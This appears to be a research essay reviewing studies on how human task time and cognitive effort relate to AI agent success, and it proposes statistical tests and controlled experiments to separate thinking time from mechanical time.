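In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six people and several AI agent set-ups do the same 84 tasks in 15 text-terminal programs, using only the keyboard. They measured two kinds of effort, which they call interpretation (working out what to do) and operation (pressing keys). They measured interpretation by the number of reasoning tokens for agents, and by the time from the first screen to the first submission for people. For both, they measured operation by the number of key presses, with Shift and Ctrl counted separately.

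Tasks that took people more effort also tended to take agents more effort, on both measures but more strongly for operation. People and agents had similar overall success rates, but they often succeeded on different tasks. The pattern was the same in all five agent set-ups, some of which received the screen as text and others as an image. Human effort can therefore predict an agent's effort fairly well without predicting its success well.

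The measure of human interpretation is total time, including typing, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't isolate mental effort. A researcher could roughly correct for this by using the number of key presses to estimate typing time and subtracting it. Someone who takes two minutes and presses 100 keys spends about 20 seconds typing at the standard 0.2 seconds per key, which leaves 100 seconds for reading, waiting and thinking. The researcher could do this for all 84 tasks and check whether the remaining time predicts the agents' results better than the full time does. The human times would be imprecise because they come from only six people.

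### Estimating the thinking before each click

In *TaskSense*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the thinking itself. They recorded a total of 7.5 hours of five people thinking aloud during ordinary computer work, and concluded that a short chain of mental steps comes before most actions. They sorted these steps into eight types and gave each type a formula for its difficulty.

| Type of step | Example | What makes it harder |
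|---|---|---|
| Orient | Work out which line to fill in next | More steps done and still to do |
| Find | Locate the font-size button | More candidates on the screen |
| Extract | Get a location from a document | More information to look through |
| Recall | Remember what was copied earlier | More steps since then |
| Decide | Choose a hotel | More options |
| Compute | Find the largest value | A more complex calculation |
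| Create | Write a comment | More to write |
| Verify | Check a finished chart | More to check |

Most of the formulas are logarithmic. Finding a button among n candidates has a difficulty of log(n + 1), so finding one among 63 is twice as hard as finding one among seven. A language model extracts a task's steps from a record of the screens and actions, and the task's difficulty is a weighted sum over all those steps.

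On 18 tasks, these estimates accounted for 28% of the variation in how long people spent on each step. The figure rose to 46% with steps that people had annotated. Yin and colleagues then ran four AI agents on the same tasks and found that they succeeded less often on steps estimated to be harder, particularly for some types of step.

This comes closest to direct evidence that AI systems fail where people have to think. But finding a button and extracting a fact from a document are mostly navigating and reading, so the estimates partly measure mechanical work. The difficult steps also took people longer in total. The estimates would show that thinking matters more than time only if they predicted agent failures better than each step's total time does, and 18 tasks are too few for a convincing comparison.

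### METR's messiness score

METR has tested whether anything besides length predicts success on its tasks. It rated each task on 16 features that make real work messy, such as an environment that changes while the agent is working or mistakes that can't be undone. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. Kwa and colleagues compared each task's average success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points relative to that prediction, so four extra points would turn a predicted 60% into about 28%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length didn't explain (an R² of 0.251).

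METR chose some of the features because models seemed to find them hard, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would with features chosen in advance. The score also doesn't separate thinking from mechanical work. It includes both a changing environment, which mainly requires repeated checking, and an incomplete specification, which requires decisions. The result is reasonable evidence that task time leaves out an important factor, but that factor may not be thinking.

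### Predicting success on unseen coding tasks

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predict whether an agent will solve a coding task that no agent has attempted. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, rates most of the task's features, and a second model explores the code and rates the rest. One rating, for logical reasoning, runs from 1 for mechanical execution to 5 for deep reasoning about unusual cases. Another covers how much of the code someone would need to understand or change. A statistical model trained on other tasks converts the ratings into a difficulty estimate. Ge and colleagues also use a numerical summary of the task text and its solution, extracted from another language model.

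The tests measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, the first column of results uses only each agent's average success rate. The last column is an upper limit because it comes from a model given the agents' results on the same tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent's average only | With task features | Upper limit |
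|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software issues) | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The features close between 30% and 54% of the gap to the upper limit. They work less well on an unfamiliar benchmark. After training on the other three benchmarks, the best version had an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. A difficulty formula based on thinking time could also lose accuracy on a new kind of task.

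Ge and colleagues report how much the repository, the tests and the reference solution each add to the predictions, but not how much weight each rating receives, so we can't tell whether the reasoning rating matters more than the amount of code. They also don't include human time as a predictor, which would be easy to add because every issue in SWE-bench Verified has a time estimate. If the reasoning rating still improved the predictions with that estimate included, that would be some evidence that total time doesn't fully reflect the thinking a task requires.

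In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) use features that a program can count, with no ratings, to predict whether an agent will succeed in at least one attempt at a task. They studied 45,769 tasks that one agent, based on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted an average of 4.8 times each, and tested the predictions on 9,154 tasks they had set aside.

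| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Reference solution, such as lines deleted and number of separate edits | 0.846 |
| Repository, such as number of files and folders | 0.839 |
| Wording and length of the instructions | 0.599 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The three most important features were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate edits and the distance between those edits. The agent did worse as these increased. They look like measures of mechanical work, but they may predict failure because they reflect the thinking required, since a fix with edits in many places is usually also harder to work out.

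The result for repositories may be less impressive than it looks. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data by task, and the tasks come from 1,553 repositories with about 30 tasks each on average, so most test tasks probably came from repositories that also supplied training tasks. File and folder counts could therefore improve the model's predictions by identifying repositories where the agent usually does well, without measuring how hard it is to find the right code. Dividing the data by repository would test this.

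*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) rates the volume of work in a task separately from its cognitive demands. Researchers can therefore test whether volume still predicts AI failure among tasks with the same cognitive demands. This is close to testing whether mechanical time predicts failure, although volume is a rating and not a measurement in minutes.

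Pay is a cruder measure than human time of how much work a task involves. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, seems to show no clear link between what a job paid and how often AI models succeeded at it. This is only weak evidence against human time as a measure of difficulty, because pay can also reflect urgency, the client's budget and time spent dealing with the client.

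### Working backwards from AI results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) predicts human time from AI results. The paper contrasts this with *TaskSense*, which requires someone to model the mental steps in each task, whereas BRIDGE needs only records of which models solved which tasks. BRIDGE uses nearly the same equation as van der Linden's for a correct answer, with AI models in place of people. Liu and colleagues estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from results on METR's 170 tasks and several other benchmarks. For METR's tasks, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time was nearly a straight line, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

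They also applied the line to Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems not used to fit it. The predicted times were within a factor of two of the recorded human times for 92.3% of the problems, but R² was only 0.45. Liu and colleagues had left out the problems that no model solved, which probably narrowed the range of difficulty and so lowered the R².

BRIDGE supports total time as a rough scale, and it also offers a way to test whether thinking time predicts AI failure better. Suppose a task takes people an hour but is one unit harder for AI systems than a typical hour-long task. BRIDGE would then predict a human time of about two and a quarter hours. If AI systems fail mainly where people have to think, thinking should take up an unusually large share of people's time on tasks like this, and a small share on tasks that are easy for AI systems given their length. Checking this would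 require labelled recordings of people doing the tasks but no new AI runs.

### Finding the step where a run fails

Another approach is to look at where failed attempts go wrong. METR's 63 labelled failures were an early example, but they come from 2023 and 2024 models, and METR sorted them by what the model did wrong. A label such as "gave up too early" doesn't show what a person would have been doing at that point in the task.

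Newer work on graphical interfaces looks at smaller units. Yin and colleagues compare agents' success on individual steps, and *ComponentBench* (2026) examines failures on individual interface components. For each task, *ComponentBench* replays a recording of a person doing it and measures 24 features of the screens the person passed through, including the size of the targets, the space between them and how many layers of pop-ups cover them. The replay matters because many menus and panels exist only after someone opens them.

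Researchers could apply the same idea to time. For each failed attempt, they would find the first error that the agent never recovered from and match it to the same point in a recording of a successful baseliner. Suppose that thinking takes up 20% of the baseliners' time, but 60% of the failures occur at points where the baseliners were thinking. The failure rate per thinking minute is then (60/20) / (40/80), or six times the rate per mechanical minute. This is the ratio needed for the model with separate failure rates for mechanical and thinking time.

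The calculation assumes that agents had an equal chance to fail at every point. An agent that goes wrong while reading the instructions never reaches the later diagnosis, so each minute should count only for the attempts that got that far. The decisive error is also hard to find. An agent may misread a requirement in the first minute and fail a test an hour later. It may also write a script that replaces most of what the person did, leaving no human step to match to the error.

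### A direct test

A direct test needs four human times for each task and the results of several AI systems on the same tasks. The four times are for reading (R), typing and navigating (I), waiting (W) and thinking (C). Searching can be divided among them. One simple formula is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = A − b_R ln R − b_I ln I − b_W ln W − b_C ln C

Here p is the chance of success and A represents each AI system's ability. Each b gives the effect of one kind of time. If only thinking matters, b_C should be clearly positive and the other three close to zero.

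The formula has some awkward features. Many tasks involve no waiting, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researcher has to add a small amount, such as one second, to every time. It also treats an increase in typing from two seconds to four as having the same effect as an increase from one hour to two. A weighted total avoids both problems:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (ln h − ln(w_R × R + w_I × I + w_W × W + C))

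Each weight, w, is how many minutes of thinking one minute of another activity counts as. If all the weights are 1, the formula is METR's success curve, and if they are all 0, only thinking time counts. Setting the weight for waiting to 0 and the others to 1 gives the active time that D'Oro and colleagues use. The researcher can compare these measures within one formula and estimate weights between 0 and 1 from the data.

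A formula with more numbers to estimate will nearly always fit the data used to estimate them better, so the comparison has to use tasks that neither formula was fitted to. The researcher can divide the tasks into five groups, fit each formula to four of them and predict the fifth, repeating until each group has been predicted once. Closely related tasks, such as issues from one repository, should stay in the same group.

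AUC measures only how well a formula ranks its predictions, so it isn't enough on its own to compare the formulas. A formula that predicted a 51% chance of success for every success and 49% for every failure would get a perfect AUC. Log loss also measures how accurate the probabilities are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to what happened. Predicting an 80% chance of success gives a log loss of 0.22 if the system succeeds and 1.61 if it fails.

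The success curve should also become steeper if thinking time is the better measure, because tasks at the same point on the scale would be more alike. But the slope can change for other reasons. If thinking time grows in proportion to total time raised to the power 0.8, its curve will be 25% steeper even though both curves make identical predictions. The researcher therefore has to adjust for how widely each kind of time varies and give more weight to predictions on new tasks.

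The comparison also has to use the same tasks for both curves. Liu and colleagues found steeper curves for METR's tasks and SWE-bench than for GDPval and a set of machine-learning competitions, so changing the tasks can change the slope even when researchers measure time the same way.

### Why existing data can't settle it

The parts of task time tend to increase together. A task that takes ten times as long usually involves much more time on both reading and thinking, so it is hard to tell which one causes AI systems to fail. Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor, which is 1/(1 − r²) for two predictors with correlation r.

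| Correlation between two parts | Variance inflation factor | Increase in margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 times |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 times |

If the two parts of task time have a correlation of 0.9, a study needs about five times as many tasks to estimate the effect of thinking time as precisely as it could if they were uncorrelated. Al-Haque and Johnson removed overlapping features with a variance inflation factor above 10. That works when the aim is only to predict success, but a study that removed either reading time or thinking time could not compare them.

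Restricting the study to tasks of similar length would lower the correlation between reading and thinking time, but it would also reduce the variation in both, so the estimates would be no more precise. Choosing tasks that take mostly reading or mostly thinking would help more, such as checking a long list against a simple rule or solving a hard problem stated in two sentences.

Long tasks are a particular problem because only 5 of METR's 31 longest had measured human times in January 2026. Long tasks matter most for the best current systems, which fail too few short tasks to test whether separated time predicts failure better. With b set to 1, METR's curve gives a system with a 12-hour horizon a 96% chance of success on a half-hour task.

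AI estimates can't yet supply the missing times. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long experts would need for various tasks. On Cybench, both models put the problems in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates covered too narrow a range to separate the longer issues well. Estimating the thinking time within a task would presumably be even harder.

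Labelling recordings also takes a lot of work. The 143 hours of recordings that METR labelled for its study of open-source developers contain about 51,000 ten-second stretches. The 2,529 hours of attempts that Kwa and colleagues used would contain about 910,000. For many of these stretches, a labeller would have to decide whether the person was thinking or just reading.

Those decisions would put thinking time at a disadvantage in the test, because labelling errors affect thinking time but not total time, which comes from a clock. If labelling errors account for a fifth of the variation in the logarithm of measured thinking time, the estimated effect of thinking time will be about a fifth too small. Total time could then predict failure better even if thinking were the cause of most failures. Having two people label the same sample of recordings would show roughly how large the errors are.

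Some tests should also use tasks from outside METR's suite. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that its results don't follow METR's pattern, in which success depends mainly on human time, so separated time has more room to improve predictions on its tasks. But much of the agents' trouble on those tasks is with mechanical work, such as closing pop-ups, so removing mechanical time could make the predictions worse.

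### Changing one part at a time

An experiment avoids the problem of correlated parts by changing one part on purpose. The researcher creates several versions of a bug that all require the same diagnosis. One version has more documentation to read, another has the same mistake in more places, and a third takes longer to build.

The next table uses an invented task that takes a person 30 minutes: 10 of reading, 5 of typing and navigating, 5 of waiting and 10 of thinking. Each other version adds 30 minutes of mechanical time. The AI system succeeds 67% of the time on the original, and b is 1.

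| Version | Every minute counts | Waiting doesn't count | Only thinking counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| More to read | 50% | 48% | 67% |
| More edits | 50% | 48% | 67% |
| Slower build | 50% | 67% | 67% |

About 130 independent runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 67% to 50%. The experiment would need more than one bug, because the result from a single bug might depend on something peculiar to it. A few dozen bugs, with several runs of every version, would be better.

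The system also has to solve the bugs at least sometimes, because extra mechanical work can't lower a success rate that is already zero. In the data that Al-Haque and Johnson studied, the agent solved 49.8% of the tasks every time and never solved 32.5% of them.

*What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) uses a similar method to create tasks for agents that work across several apps. All versions of a task use the same apps and steps and differ only in the amount of relevant data and the number of misleading items. The easiest versions have 1 or 2 groups of relevant items and 2 to 5 irrelevant items that are clearly different from the relevant ones. The hardest have 5 to 8 groups and 12 to 20 misleading items, some of which differ from a correct item in only one field.

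These versions vary the thinking as well as the mechanical work. Copying more data is mostly mechanical, but telling near-identical entries apart takes careful comparison. To test the effect of mechanical time, an experiment would have to change the amount of data while keeping the misleading items the same.

Researchers could also change the interface. Hu and colleagues had three leading coding tools each build versions of the 15 terminal programs, producing 45 programs with the same required functions. Some worked correctly but took agents more reasoning to use. A researcher could instead keep the on-screen hints the same and increase only the number of key presses needed for each command, which would add typing without making the program harder to understand.

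Each version needs human attempts too, since a change meant to add only reading may also make people think more. METR's test with meaningless file names was similarly hard to interpret because the instructions changed along with the names. *ComponentBench* addresses a related problem by recording the difficulty its designers intended separately from the difficulty they measure in the finished task. Each person should attempt only one version of a bug, because anyone who has already found it no longer needs to diagnose it.

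Limits on the agent can also distort the results. The agent in Al-Haque and Johnson's data had to stop after 100 steps, and the agent that Ge and colleagues used to explore code had 240 seconds for each command. Under such limits, an agent could fail the version with more edits because it ran out of steps, or the version with a slow build because the command timed out, even if it had found the right fix.
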